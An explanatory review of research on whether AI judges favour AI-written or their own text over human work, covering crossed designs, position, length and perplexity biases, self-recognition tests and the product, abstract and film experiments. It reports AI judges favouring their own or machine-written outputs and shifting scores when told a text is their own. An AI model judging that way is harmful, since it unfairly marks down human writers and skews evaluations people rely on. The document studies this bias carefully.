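# Do AI judges favour AI work, and human judges human work? The evidence on evaluator bias toward one's own kind of author

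## How a bias toward one's own kind of author is defined and measured

An AI judge is a language model asked to score a piece of work or choose between pieces of work. Research papers usually call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. At first, AI judges mostly compared chatbots with one another. They now also score essays, research ideas, job applications and medical answers, some produced by people and others by machines. If AI judges favour AI work, or human judges favour human work, the result depends partly on who does the judging. Several research groups have looked for such a bias, and their results conflict.

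AI judges work in two common formats, and *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes a prompt for each. In pairwise comparison, the model receives a question and two answers, with instructions to act as an impartial judge, weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and creativity, and finish by naming the better answer or declaring a tie. In single-answer grading, the model receives one answer and finishes with a score from 1 to 10. Pairwise comparison catches finer differences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates. Single-answer grading requires fewer judgements when there are many candidates, but its scores may shift if the judge model changes.

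AI judges appeal mostly because they cost less than human ones. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, paid an English teacher $140 to rate 200 stories and less than $5 for a model to do it. AI judges also agree with people fairly often. When Zheng and colleagues set ties aside, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of votes, and the experts agreed with each other on 81%. This doesn't rule out a bias, because agreement was near 100% when one chatbot was far better than the other but only about 70% when the two were close, and a small bias would matter most in close calls.

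### Why a liking for AI text is not yet a bias

If an AI judge gives machine-written essays an average score of 8 and human essays 6.5, the judge may favour machine writing, or the machine essays may be better. The scores alone are consistent with either explanation. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) likewise notes that when a model picks its own answer over a rival's, the choice may come from better quality, bias, or both.

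The raw gap can understate or overstate a judge's bias. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, simulated a judge that adds a fixed 0.25 points to its own text's score, and varied only that text's quality. When the judge's own text was worse than the competition, the bonus offset part of the deficit and the judge looked close to neutral. When its own text was better, the raw gap was much larger than the bonus. The raw gap was about the same size as the bonus only when the texts were equally good.

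Measuring the bias requires a second opinion on quality, which in studies of human and machine work usually comes from human judges.

### The crossed design

In a crossed design, both kinds of judge rate both kinds of work. This gives four averages. Each judge's preference gap is its average score for AI work minus its average score for human work, and the measure of own-kind preference is the difference between the two gaps:

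(AI judge's score for AI work − AI judge's score for human work) − (human judges' score for AI work − human judges' score for human work)

Here is an invented example, with essays on a 10-point scale.

| | AI essays | Human essays | Preference gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge | 8.0 | 6.5 | +1.5 |
| Human judges | 6.2 | 5.8 | +0.4 |

The difference of gaps is 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1 points. The AI judge here gives higher scores to everybody, but this cancels out because each gap is calculated within a single row. A real advantage in quality also cancels out if both kinds of judge respond to it equally. When judges choose between pairs, as in the experiments on product listings, paper abstracts and film summaries, the gap is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the AI work. The measure is then the AI judge's share minus the human judge's.

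A little algebra shows how much the 1.1 leaves open. Let *q* be the true quality advantage of the AI essays, *a* the AI judge's lean toward AI work, and *h* the human judges' lean toward AI work, which is negative if they favour people. The AI judge's gap is then *q* + *a*, the human gap is *q* + *h*, and the difference is *a* − *h*. All of these fit the table exactly:

- *q* = 0.4, *a* = 1.1, *h* = 0. The people are neutral and the AI judge is biased.
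- *q* = 1.5, *a* = 0, *h* = −1.1. The AI judge is neutral and the people mark machine essays down.
- *q* = 0.95, *a* = 0.55, *h* = −0.55. Each side favours its own.
- *q* = 0, *a* = 1.5, *h* = 0.4. Both sides overrate machine essays, the AI judge more so.

More essays or more judges wouldn't help, because extra data only makes the same four averages more precise. The difference also doesn't show which judge is right. For some questions, such as how enjoyable a story is, it isn't obvious that either judge has to be wrong.

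Economists who study discrimination ran into this problem earlier. Price and Wolfers (2010), in *Racial Discrimination Among NBA Referees*, found that basketball players received more personal fouls from refereeing crews of the opposite race than from crews of their own. Their results could not show whether white or black referees were the source. Feld, Salamanca and Hamermesh (2012), in *Endophilia or Exophobia*, addressed the problem in exam marking by having a random group of students at Maastricht University leave their names off their exams, as a neutral baseline. Across 1,495 exams and 42 graders, they found that graders favoured students of their own nationality but did not mark other nationalities down. They found neither effect by gender.

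Blind grading works because removing a name from an exam doesn't change the answers. Authorship is harder to remove from a paragraph when the phrasing gives it away. Zheng and colleagues noted a similar problem with chatbots, since it is hard to rewrite one model's answer in another's style without changing its quality. A neutral baseline is therefore harder to get for the writing itself than for author labels.

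### Own kind, own model, same family, label

Four different things tend to go by the name of "self-preference" or "AI bias", and they need different evidence.

- *Own-kind preference* is a judge's extra liking for work by its own kind of author, machine for machine or person for person. It takes the crossed design, with both kinds of judge on both kinds of work.
- *Own-model preference* is a model's extra liking for text from that same model, beyond any liking for machine text in general. It takes text from several models, plus some independent measure of how good each text is.
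- *Same-family preference* is a model's extra liking for text from related models, such as others by the same developer. It takes a comparison of related with unrelated models at equal quality, with the judge's own text left out.
- *Label bias* is a change in judgement that comes from being told who wrote the work, whether or not what the judge hears is true. It takes identical work under different labels, and ideally a version with no label, as in the experiment with rewrites of the French novelist Raymond Queneau.

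Own-model preference is in one respect easier to study than own-kind preference. If every text comes from a machine, a human rater's preference for human writing does not clearly favour any of them, so human scores are a safer measure of quality. But human raters become one of the two groups being tested for bias once some of the texts come from people.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues relied on human scores in this way. They collected 5,364 responses from nine models, had three trained people rate each one, and had the same nine models rate them too. They then fitted a regression, which in words is:

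AI judge's score = the judge's general leniency + (slope × human score) + own-model bonus + same-family bonus + an adjustment for the quality being rated + error

The slope accounts for judges whose scores follow human scores only loosely. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own text a positive bonus, while Llama 3 8B gave its own text a negative one. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. The bonuses were small, but scores near the top were so close that a difference of 0.02 between two leading models was about the size of the bias. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the method assumes that the human ratings are unbiased. Replacing those ratings with scores from unrelated models left the results much the same. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) bases its whole measure on that kind of substitute.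 It takes the score a judge gives its own answer and subtracts a consensus score from several models.

Random errors in judging can also look like bias. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a model which gets a hard question wrong may also be poor at judging answers to it, so it will sometimes choose its own wrong answer by mistake. They therefore count as bias only how much more often a judge favours its own poor answer than a similarly poor answer from a comparable model.

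*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separates own-model preference from label bias. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each picked sets of 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, so no model's prose style could show. The models then scored all the sets on a 7-point scale without knowing who had picked them. Seven of the ten gave their own sets higher average scores. After the researchers controlled for the quality of the sets and the severity of the judges, and dropped two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, the own-model effect was 0.003 points.

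The researchers then added labels. Calling a set "your own selection" rather than the work of "another language model" raised its score by 0.43 points on average, whoever had actually picked it. As the Maastricht economists had done, they compared labelled scores with unlabelled ones to see which label caused the shift. In six of the ten models, the "own" label raised scores and the "other" label lowered them. No label named a human author, so the experiment shows how models treat themselves and other models but provides little evidence about how they treat AI work compared with human work.

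### Position, length and perplexity

Other habits of AI judges can pass for a liking for AI work when a study doesn't control for them.

Position bias is a tendency to pick whichever option comes first, or second, whatever its content. To test for it, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, showed both answers to a judge, and then swapped the order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65% of cases, and Claude-v1 in only 24%. Claude-v1 favoured the first answer 75% of the time. The answers were nearly alike, which made the test hard. But a study that always showed the AI text first could get a large preference gap from position bias alone. Researchers usually correct for this by asking the judge twice, once in each order, and counting a win only if the same answer wins both times. They can also randomise the order, which balances out the bias on average over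 many pairs.

Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a tendency to favour longer work even when the extra length adds nothing. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing numbered lists and padded each one by adding a reworded copy of the list before the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) also found length bias in judges that handle images as well as text. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that length bias differs between model families, so a correction that suits one developer's models may not suit another's.

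If human and AI judges favour longer work equally, length doesn't affect the difference of gaps. If only one group favours it, length can distort the measure. For example, if the AI work in a study is longer and only the AI judge rewards length, the result will look just like own-kind preference.

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a given model. A language model assigns each word a probability given the words before it. For a text of *n* words with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

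perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

If a model gives the three words in "the cat sat" probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, their product is 1/64. The cube root of 64 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. This means the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among four equally likely words each time. If the last word were "filibustered", with a probability of 0.001, the product would fall to 1/8,000 and the perplexity would rise to 20. Real models work with word fragments, but the calculation is the same. Perplexity depends on both the text and the model, so the same sentence can have a higher perplexity under one model than under another.

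Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model, could help explain several of these preferences at once. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that models rate low-perplexity text higher than people do, whether or not the model wrote it. A model's own text is usually predictable to it, and text from a closely related model may well be too. A preference for predictable text could then show up as own-model preference, same-family preference or, if machine text in general is more predictable to machines, own-kind preference. Chae and colleagues count their blind result against this idea, since each model had a recognisable pattern of choices but didn't favour its own. This seems fairly weak evidence, because every judge was reading the same pre-written sentences.

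### Two studies from 2023

Zheng and colleagues were also among the first to look for own-model preference, which they called "self-enhancement bias". Six models answered 80 questions, and both AI judges and 58 people, mostly graduate students, voted on the answers. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than the people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and GPT-4 and Claude-v1 also favoured some other models. The researchers concluded that their data were too limited to determine whether the models had a self-enhancement bias. The study could not test own-kind preference because it included no human answers.

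Chiang and Lee did have human work. They took 200 stories by people from a Reddit writing forum and 200 on the same prompts by GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. Three English teachers and four AI judges rated them all on 5-point scales. Their averages fill all four cells of the crossed design. These are the preference gaps, where a minus sign means a preference for the human stories:

| | Grammar | Cohesion | Likability | Relevance |
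|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | −0.20 | −1.10 | −1.19 | −0.97 |
| ChatGPT | −0.85 | −1.07 | −0.85 | −1.27 |
| text-davinci-003 | −0.15 | −0.28 | −0.15 | −0.38 |
| text-curie-001 | +0.04 | 0.00 | +0.01 | −0.05 |

ChatGPT preferred the human stories on every measure, as the teachers did, even though OpenAI developed both ChatGPT and GPT-2. Its difference of gaps averages about −0.15, so overall it favoured the human stories slightly more than the teachers did. ChatGPT may still have had some bias toward machine text, since its gap on likability was 0.34 points smaller than the teachers', but the difference in quality was large enough to outweigh any such bias.

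The other two models in the table show how the measure can go wrong. On likability, text-curie-001 gave almost every story a score close to 3, but its difference of gaps is 1.20 points, which looks like a large own-kind preference. A judge that can't tell good stories from bad will have a gap near zero. The teachers strongly prefer the human stories, so a gap near zero looks like favouritism toward machines by comparison.

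The model text-davinci-003 rated the human stories higher than the machine ones, but by a smaller gap than the teachers did, partly because its scores fell in a narrow range. Dividing each gap by the judge's own standard deviation corrects for this. The relevance gap is then about 0.7 for the teachers and about 0.5 for the model, which removes most of the disagreement, but the likability gap is still 1.0 for the teachers and 0.4 for the model. The remaining difference could reflect a bias toward machine text, or it could be noise, since the model's likability scores for individual stories correlated only weakly with the teachers'.

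## News summaries: do models favour their own text or machine text in general?

Models came closer to matching human writers on news summaries than GPT-2 had on stories. By 2023, people disagreed about whether the models' summaries or the human ones were better. Much of the early evidence that AI judges favour AI text comes from these summaries. That evidence is now dated, because developers have replaced all the models involved (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2). But it raised a question that researchers still argue over: when a model picks its own summary over a person's, is it favouring its own writing or machine writing in general?

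### GPT-4 scores GPT-3.5 and freelance writers

In *G-EVAL*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) tried to build a better AI judge and also checked it for bias. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the scoring criteria, writes its own evaluation steps, and then fills in a form with a score. Because models tend to give the same whole number repeatedly, the researchers averaged 20 scores for each summary. On a standard test of news summaries, these averages had a rank correlation of 0.514 with human ratings, higher than earlier automatic methods achieved.

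Liu and colleagues tested for bias using data that Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues had collected for *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023). Freelance writers had summarised news articles, and annotators had compared each summary with one by text-davinci-003, the version of GPT-3.5 that also rated Chiang and Lee's stories. Liu's team grouped the pairs by whether people preferred the human summary, preferred the machine summary, or rated them equally good. GPT-4 gave the machine summaries a higher average score in all three groups, including the one where people preferred the human summaries.

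GPT-4 did respond to quality, scoring the human summaries higher in the group where people liked them than in the group where people didn't. The averages all fell between 3.75 and 4, so human and machine summaries differed by at most a quarter of a point.

The "equally good" group is the easiest to interpret because the human preference gap there is zero, so the difference of gaps is simply the gap in GPT-4's scores, which was positive. However, the annotators barely agreed with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The human summaries that "people preferred" were therefore not reliably better, and a second set of annotators might have sorted the pairs quite differently. The result probably shows that GPT-4 had a small but consistent preference for GPT-3.5's summaries while people had no consistent preference. It is weaker evidence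 that GPT-4 went against a clear human preference.

Liu and colleagues suggested this low agreement as one explanation. They suggested as another explanation that a model may apply the same idea of a good summary when it writes and when it judges. They called the study preliminary and warned that if developers trained models on such scores, the models could drift toward their own criteria and away from what people want.

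GPT-4 was not judging its own text here. It may have favoured machine writing in general, or only writing by another OpenAI model. The experiment had only one machine writer, so its results can't show which.

### Three models judge their own summaries

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) included several machine writers. It used 1,000 articles from each of two collections that come with human summaries, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the smallest Llama 2 chat model summarised the articles, in one sentence for XSUM and in three or four short highlights for CNN/DailyMail. The same three models then judged the summaries without being told who wrote them.

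The researchers measured preference in two ways:

- In the pairwise version, a model saw its own summary beside one by another model or a person and chose the one it preferred. The score is the probability that the model gave to its own summary, averaged over both orders. A score of 0.5 means no preference.
- In the individual version, a model rated one summary at a time from 1 to 5. The researchers then divided its rating of its own summary by the sum of that rating and its rating of the rival summary, so 0.5 again means no preference.

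In the pairwise version, GPT-4 clearly favoured its own summaries, with average scores of 0.705 on XSUM and 0.912 on CNN/DailyMail. GPT-3.5 scored 0.582 on XSUM but 0.431 on CNN/DailyMail, where it leaned toward its rivals' summaries. Llama 2 scored about 0.51 on both. Position bias explains at least part of the gap between GPT-4 and the other two models, since swapping the order of the summaries reversed Llama 2's choice 89% of the time, GPT-3.5's 58% and GPT-4's 25%.

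All three models showed their greatest self-preference when the rival summary was human. GPT-4's individual ratings on XSUM give an idea of how much of this had to do with GPT-4's own writing:

| Rival summary | GPT-4's score for its own summary |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.510 |
| Claude 2 | 0.514 |
| Llama 2 | 0.534 |
| Human | 0.596 |

A judge would score 0.596 if it rated its own summary about 4.4 and the human one 3. A score of 0.510 corresponds to ratings of about 4.4 and 4.2. Converting the averages this way is rough, but it implies that GPT-4 rated its own summaries about 5% higher than those of GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, and rated theirs about 40% higher than the human ones. So most of what looks like self-preference on XSUM was a preference for machine summaries over human ones. On CNN/DailyMail, both differences were small and about equal.

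We can't tell whether that preference was a bias, because no people judged these summaries for comparison. The human summaries may have been worse for the purpose. The CNN/DailyMail ones are clipped news highlights, such as "Man says pickup truck was folded in half; he just has cut on face", and were not written to compete with a chatbot's summaries.

Panickssery and colleagues partly addressed the quality problem for pairs of models. If two models judged only on quality and agreed about it, model A's score for its own text against B's and model B's score for its own text against A's would add up to 1. The sums were above 1, so on at least some articles each model preferred its own summary, and both summaries can't have been the better one. This test doesn't work for human summaries unless the human writers judge too.

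### What the fine-tuning experiment shows about cause

Panickssery and colleagues suspected that models favour their own text because they recognise it. Before any extra training, GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those by people and two other models with 73.5% accuracy. All three models found human summaries the easiest to distinguish from their own, and Llama 2 could distinguish only the human ones.

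The researchers changed how well GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 recognised their own summaries by fine-tuning them, or training them further on a small set of examples. Each example contained two summaries of the same article and a label showing which one the model had written. As GPT-3.5 improved at recognition, its preference for its own summaries grew almost in step. The effect also carried over between collections of articles. Training GPT-3.5 on 500 examples from CNN/DailyMail raised its recognition score on XSUM from 0.535 to 0.764 and its self-preference score there from 0.582 to 0.787. Llama 2's scores changed less regularly.

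The researchers then checked whether a side effect of the extra training had produced the link. They trained other copies of the models on questions unrelated to authorship, such as which summary was longer or had more vowels. These copies' scores fell on the same straight line. The table shows GPT-3.5's scores on CNN/DailyMail after training on the same collection.

| What GPT-3.5 learned to pick | Recognition score | Self-preference score |
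|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.481 | 0.431 |
| Its own summary | 0.959 | 0.970 |
| The more readable summary | 0.617 | 0.629 |
| The longer summary | 0.169 | 0.188 |
| The summary with more vowels | 0.176 | 0.171 |

Panickssery and colleagues took this as support for a real link between recognition and preference, but the experiment doesn't rule out that GPT-3.5 had just learned to answer "the longer one" to any question of that form. The training on length contained nothing about authorship, yet afterwards the model both denied writing its own summaries and stopped preferring them. All the questions were similarly worded, showed two summaries, and asked for "1" or "2", so training on one may have changed the answers to all of them. If it did, recognition and preference would change together even if neither causes the other.

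The judges gave the retrained models' summaries an average preference of only 0.46 against those of the original models, excluding a few runs in which training had ruined the summaries. This makes it less likely that training improved the summaries and so made them both easier to recognise and worth preferring.

Panickssery and colleagues also told the models who had written each summary, sometimes truthfully and sometimes with the names swapped. On XSUM, GPT-4's self-preference was 0.73 with correct labels and 0.32 with swapped ones, so it tended to prefer whichever summary was labelled as its own. On CNN/DailyMail its self-preference barely changed (0.94 and 0.89), and Llama 2 did not respond to the labels in either collection. These results are evidence that labels can bias a model's verdict in some conditions, but not that a model recognises its own text without being told. The researchers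 claimed only initial evidence that recognition causes preference, and noted that they had not controlled for quality.

### Can models recognise their own writing?

If recognition causes self-preference, models must be able to recognise themselves in ordinary use. Two larger tests suggest that they mostly can't.

In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) adapted the security questions that banks ask their customers. Ten models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, wrote questions whose answers should help them identify themselves later. All ten then answered the questions without knowing their purpose. Finally, each model had to pick out its own answer from a set of two, three or five. The researchers removed answers that mentioned a model's or developer's name, and varied the order of the answers.

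Some models recognised their own answers on some questions, often because of a telltale opening phrase or unusual formatting, but none did so consistently. Claude 3 Opus picked its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 picked its own over Claude 3 Opus's only about 30% of the time, which suggests that the higher figure doesn't reflect self-recognition. Weak models repeatedly claimed to have written strong models' answers. When the researchers asked the models which answer they preferred, instead of which they had written, the results were much the same.

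This suggests that preference may lead to apparent self-recognition, rather than the other way round. A model that can't tell which answer it wrote may just pick the one it rates best. Recognition and preference would then go together, as they did for GPT-4's summaries, because both would reflect the same judgement of quality.

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, repeated the exercise with newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ten models each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. When asked whether they had written each text, the models were right 82.1% of the time on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones. A model that always said no would have scored 90%. When asked to pick the author from a list of all ten, they did about as well as chance. On the long texts, they picked a GPT or Claude model 97.7% of the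 time, though those models had written only 40% of the texts. In their written reasoning, the models often associated those two families with high-quality text, so they may have been judging quality when asked about authorship.

Both tests used only machine-written text. A model that can't tell its own prose from Gemini's may still be able to tell machine prose from human prose, which Panickssery and colleagues found was the easiest distinction for all three of their models. The failures are therefore evidence against recognition as the reason models prefer their own text, but much weaker evidence against it as the reason they prefer machine text in general.

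### Familiarity

A model could also favour its own text without recognising it, just because the text is predictable. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri's measurements show why this explanation is appealing and where it falls short.

Eight models judged pairs of chatbot answers that people had already voted on. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. The difference, 0.520, is the study's measure of bias, and GPT-4's was the highest of the eight. Three weaker models had negative values.

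The figure of 0.520 probably overstates GPT-4's bias. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs, and some of its rivals' few wins must have been close calls or careless votes. An unbiased judge would also disagree with many of those votes.

To test the familiarity explanation, *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers. At the same difference in perplexity, four of the six models tested this way chose their own answers about as often as other models' answers. This is good evidence that predictability matters more than authorship for those four, but they were small open models from 2023. The researchers could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, so the explanation remains untested on the model with the largest bias.

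A later study, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) by Pombal, Rei and Martins, found that familiarity did not fully explain self-preference. It had models mark answers against lists of criteria, and measured self-preference as a ratio, with values above 1 meaning that a judge favours itself. If familiarity explained everything, the ratio should have fallen to 1 for the quarter of answers that each judge found most predictable. It was 1.03 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, but 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. On the programming problems it also reached 1.88 for answers that the judge correctly identified as its own. This restores some support for the recognition explanation, although a judge may claim an answer because it likes it, as Davidson and colleagues' results suggest.

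In one experiment in *Beyond the Surface*, a separate model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote both answers in each pair in the same style, either "attractive" or humorous. With the attractive style, the bias of Llama 3.1 8B, measured against the verdicts of a panel of other models, fell from 18.7% to 7.2%, and that of the 70B version fell from 3.3% to 1.4%. So more than half of the bias in these two models depended on the wording. Rewriting removes clues that a model could use to recognise its own text, but it also makes the text less familiar, so either self-recognition or familiarity could explain the result.

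### Deserved preference and judging errors

A model that prefers its own answer may also be right. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions, where correctness can be verified by running the code or checking the answer. According to the summary of their findings in Żatuchin's *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), strong judges' preference for their own answers was mostly justified, because those answers were correct.

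This leaves the cases in which a model prefers its own wrong answer. They look like clear evidence of bias, but many may be the ordinary judging errors that Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues warned about. To estimate how often a judge would make the same mistake with no answer of its own involved, they built a control, or null model, which works as follows:

1. Take a question on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer by another model.
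2. Show the judge both answers and record the probability that it votes for its own.
3. Find a third model whose answer to the same question was also worse than the reference.
4. Put that answer in place of the judge's own, and record the probability that the judge votes for it.
5. Subtract the second probability from the first, and average over all such questions.

Suppose a judge votes for its own wrong answers 40% of the time. Earlier methods would have counted all 40 points as bias. If it also votes for other models' wrong answers 36% of the time, only the 4-point difference counts as bias toward its own answers.

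*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* applied this control to four earlier experiments, with 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. No positive bias remained in 44% of the cases, and about half lost statistical significance. The remaining bias varied widely, as these examples show.

| Judge and task | Votes for its own inferior answer | Excess over other models' inferior answers |
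|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, following instructions | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B, following instructions | 22.3% | +11.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B, following instructions | 43.5% | +22.9 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, multiple-choice questions | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| GPT-4, XSUM summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points |
| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

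The results for the smaller and larger Qwen models help explain a disagreement about size. *Beyond the Surface* reported a bias of 41.7% for the 0.5B model and only 2.1% for the 14B one, and recommended larger judges. With the control, the smallest model's choices turn out to be close to random, and the larger models have more real bias. Both papers can be right about which judge to use, because a judge that chooses at random isn't useful.

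The last two rows come from a rerun using Panickssery and colleagues' summaries, and here the effect reversed. GPT-4 was less likely to vote for its own inferior summaries than for other models' inferior ones, and GPT-3.5 behaved similarly. This is not clear evidence of a bias against its own summaries, because the control only requires both summaries to be worse than the reference, and the other model's summary may still have been much better than GPT-4's. GPT-5 also decided which summaries were inferior, and the samples were small, with 104 examples for XSUM and 59 for CNN/DailyMail. But the rerun does not support the claim that GPT-4 particularly favoured its own summaries.

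*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) also found little self-preference, using a fixed program to check whether each answer was valid. According to Żatuchin, the study saw no self-preference in four mid-tier model families but could not exclude effects smaller than 13 points. Many of the biases that remained after Roytburg and colleagues' control are smaller than that, so the two results are compatible.

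### Twenty judges and answers of equal quality

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues compared only answers that seemed equally good. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the twenty, scored every answer out of 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Three human experts sorted 1,000 of the answers into groups of similar quality, and their groups agreed with this rule on 79.8% of pairs, even though the researchers had deliberately picked hard cases.

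Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones, and a win counted only if the model chose its own answer in both orders. The researchers subtracted a baseline from the share of wins. The baseline was how often the model chose a given answer in both orders when neither answer was its own.

Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three showed almost no bias. A general tendency of models to favour themselves would not produce such an even split. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, had the largest positive bias. It firmly chose its own answer in 74.1% of comparisons, about 31 points above its baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest negative bias, at 19.3%, about 23 points below its baseline of 42.2%.

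The baseline could exaggerate the results in either direction. It includes each pair of outside answers twice, once with each answer as the target, so in effect it equals half the share of verdicts that don't change with the order. This corrects for position bias but not for a style that appeals to every judge. If all twenty models favoured LongCat's answers, LongCat's own preference for them would still count as self-preference. Ruling this out would require comparing LongCat's verdicts on its own answers with other models' verdicts on the same answers.

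### Own text or machine text

Some own-model preference remains after these controls. It is sizeable in a few models on some tasks, such as Gemma 2 9B on following instructions, but many models show none and others prefer other models' text. There is no good evidence that models generally favour their own writing, and Żatuchin found no detectable own-model effect even in an experiment that included human text.

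But most of these tests contain no human-written text, and their controls would hide a preference for machine text in general. Suppose a judge adds one point to any machine-written text and another tenth of a point to its own. Roytburg and colleagues' method compares the judge's own answer with another model's, so the full point cancels out and only the tenth remains. The same happens in Yang and colleagues' equal-quality pairs. A judge could therefore pass all of these tests and still mark down every human-written text.

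On news summaries, which include human-written ones, models seem to favour machine text in general more than their own. GPT-4 rated other models' XSUM summaries far above the human ones, and its own only slightly higher still. People did not judge those summaries, though. Liu and colleagues did have human judgements, but they tested only one machine writer, and their annotators hardly agreed with each other.

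## Product listings, paper abstracts and film summaries: the AI–AI bias experiments

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) used several machine writers as well as human judges, a combination missing from the experiments with news summaries. They asked five models and a small group of people to choose between pairs of consumer products, scientific papers or films. A person had written the description of one item in each pair, and a model had written the other description. In five of the six comparisons with people, the models chose the item with the model-written description more often than the people did.

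### Prose in place of a name

The design comes from research on discrimination in hiring. In one study, economists sent Swedish employers identical job applications, some under Swedish-sounding names and some under Arab-sounding ones, so only the name could explain a difference in the replies. Laurito and colleagues likewise kept the item the same and changed who had described it. They gave no names or labels, so the wording was the only clue to the author. This is closer to how an AI assistant would encounter such texts, but a less clean test, because the AI's descriptions may also be better written.

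The researchers made the machine texts differently for each kind of item:

- For 109 products from an e-commerce site, GPT-4 first reduced the human description to a list of features, leaving out the sales language. A model then wrote a new description from the title and the list, so it had the facts but not the human wording.
- For 100 scientific papers, a model read the whole paper without its abstract and wrote a new one. The researchers asked for roughly the length of the original, because the machine abstracts otherwise ran two to three times as long.
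- For 250 films, all from before 2013, a model received only the title and year and wrote a plot summary from memory. The human summaries came from Wikipedia.

The film test is therefore less well controlled than the others. Two summaries of the same film could include different details, or the model could get the plot wrong, so a judge may have been responding to content as well as style.

An earlier version of the study, *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), includes the wording of the prompts for products and papers. For products, the researchers told the model that a client wanted a decision and that it had to choose one option, even if the products were more or less identical. For papers, they asked which of two would be more appropriate for a literature review with room for only one. They later added a film test, in which the model chose which film to recommend for purchase.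 They used a second query to extract the model's choice from its answer, and discarded answers without a clear one.

The five models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B, all from 2023 or 2024. Each model both wrote and judged texts, giving 25 combinations of writer and judge for each kind of item. Every judge saw every pair twice, once in each order. Thirteen research assistants, six for each kind of item, judged the texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without knowing who had written what.

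### What the models and the people chose

The table shows how often each group chose the item with the machine-written description. The last column, the difference between the two shares, measures preference for one's own kind.

| Item and machine writer | AI judges | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products, GPT-4 | 89% | 36% | +53 points |
| Papers, GPT-4 | 78% | 61% | +17 points |
| Films, GPT-4 | 70% | 58% | +12 points |
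| Products, GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% | +37 points |
| Papers, GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% | +11 points |
| Films, GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% | −1 point |

People clearly preferred the human version only for products, the one category where they and the models disagreed. They leaned toward GPT-4's abstracts and both models' film summaries, which Laurito and colleagues had not expected. For papers and films, the AI judges mostly had the same preference as people, but more strongly.

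The researchers were more cautious about this in the 2024 version than in the published one. They found discrimination in the product experiment but called the paper experiment inconclusive, because models might just write better abstracts than scientists do. They also noted that an abstract is a sample of the paper's own writing, so a judge could reasonably learn something about the paper from its style. By 2025 they had added more writers and the film summaries, and they counted the remaining gap on papers as evidence of bias too.

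### Thirteen assistants as the human baseline

The human figures come from very few people, and Laurito and colleagues describe them as a preliminary, best-effort baseline. Six human assistants can easily share a taste that shoppers or scientists in general don't have.

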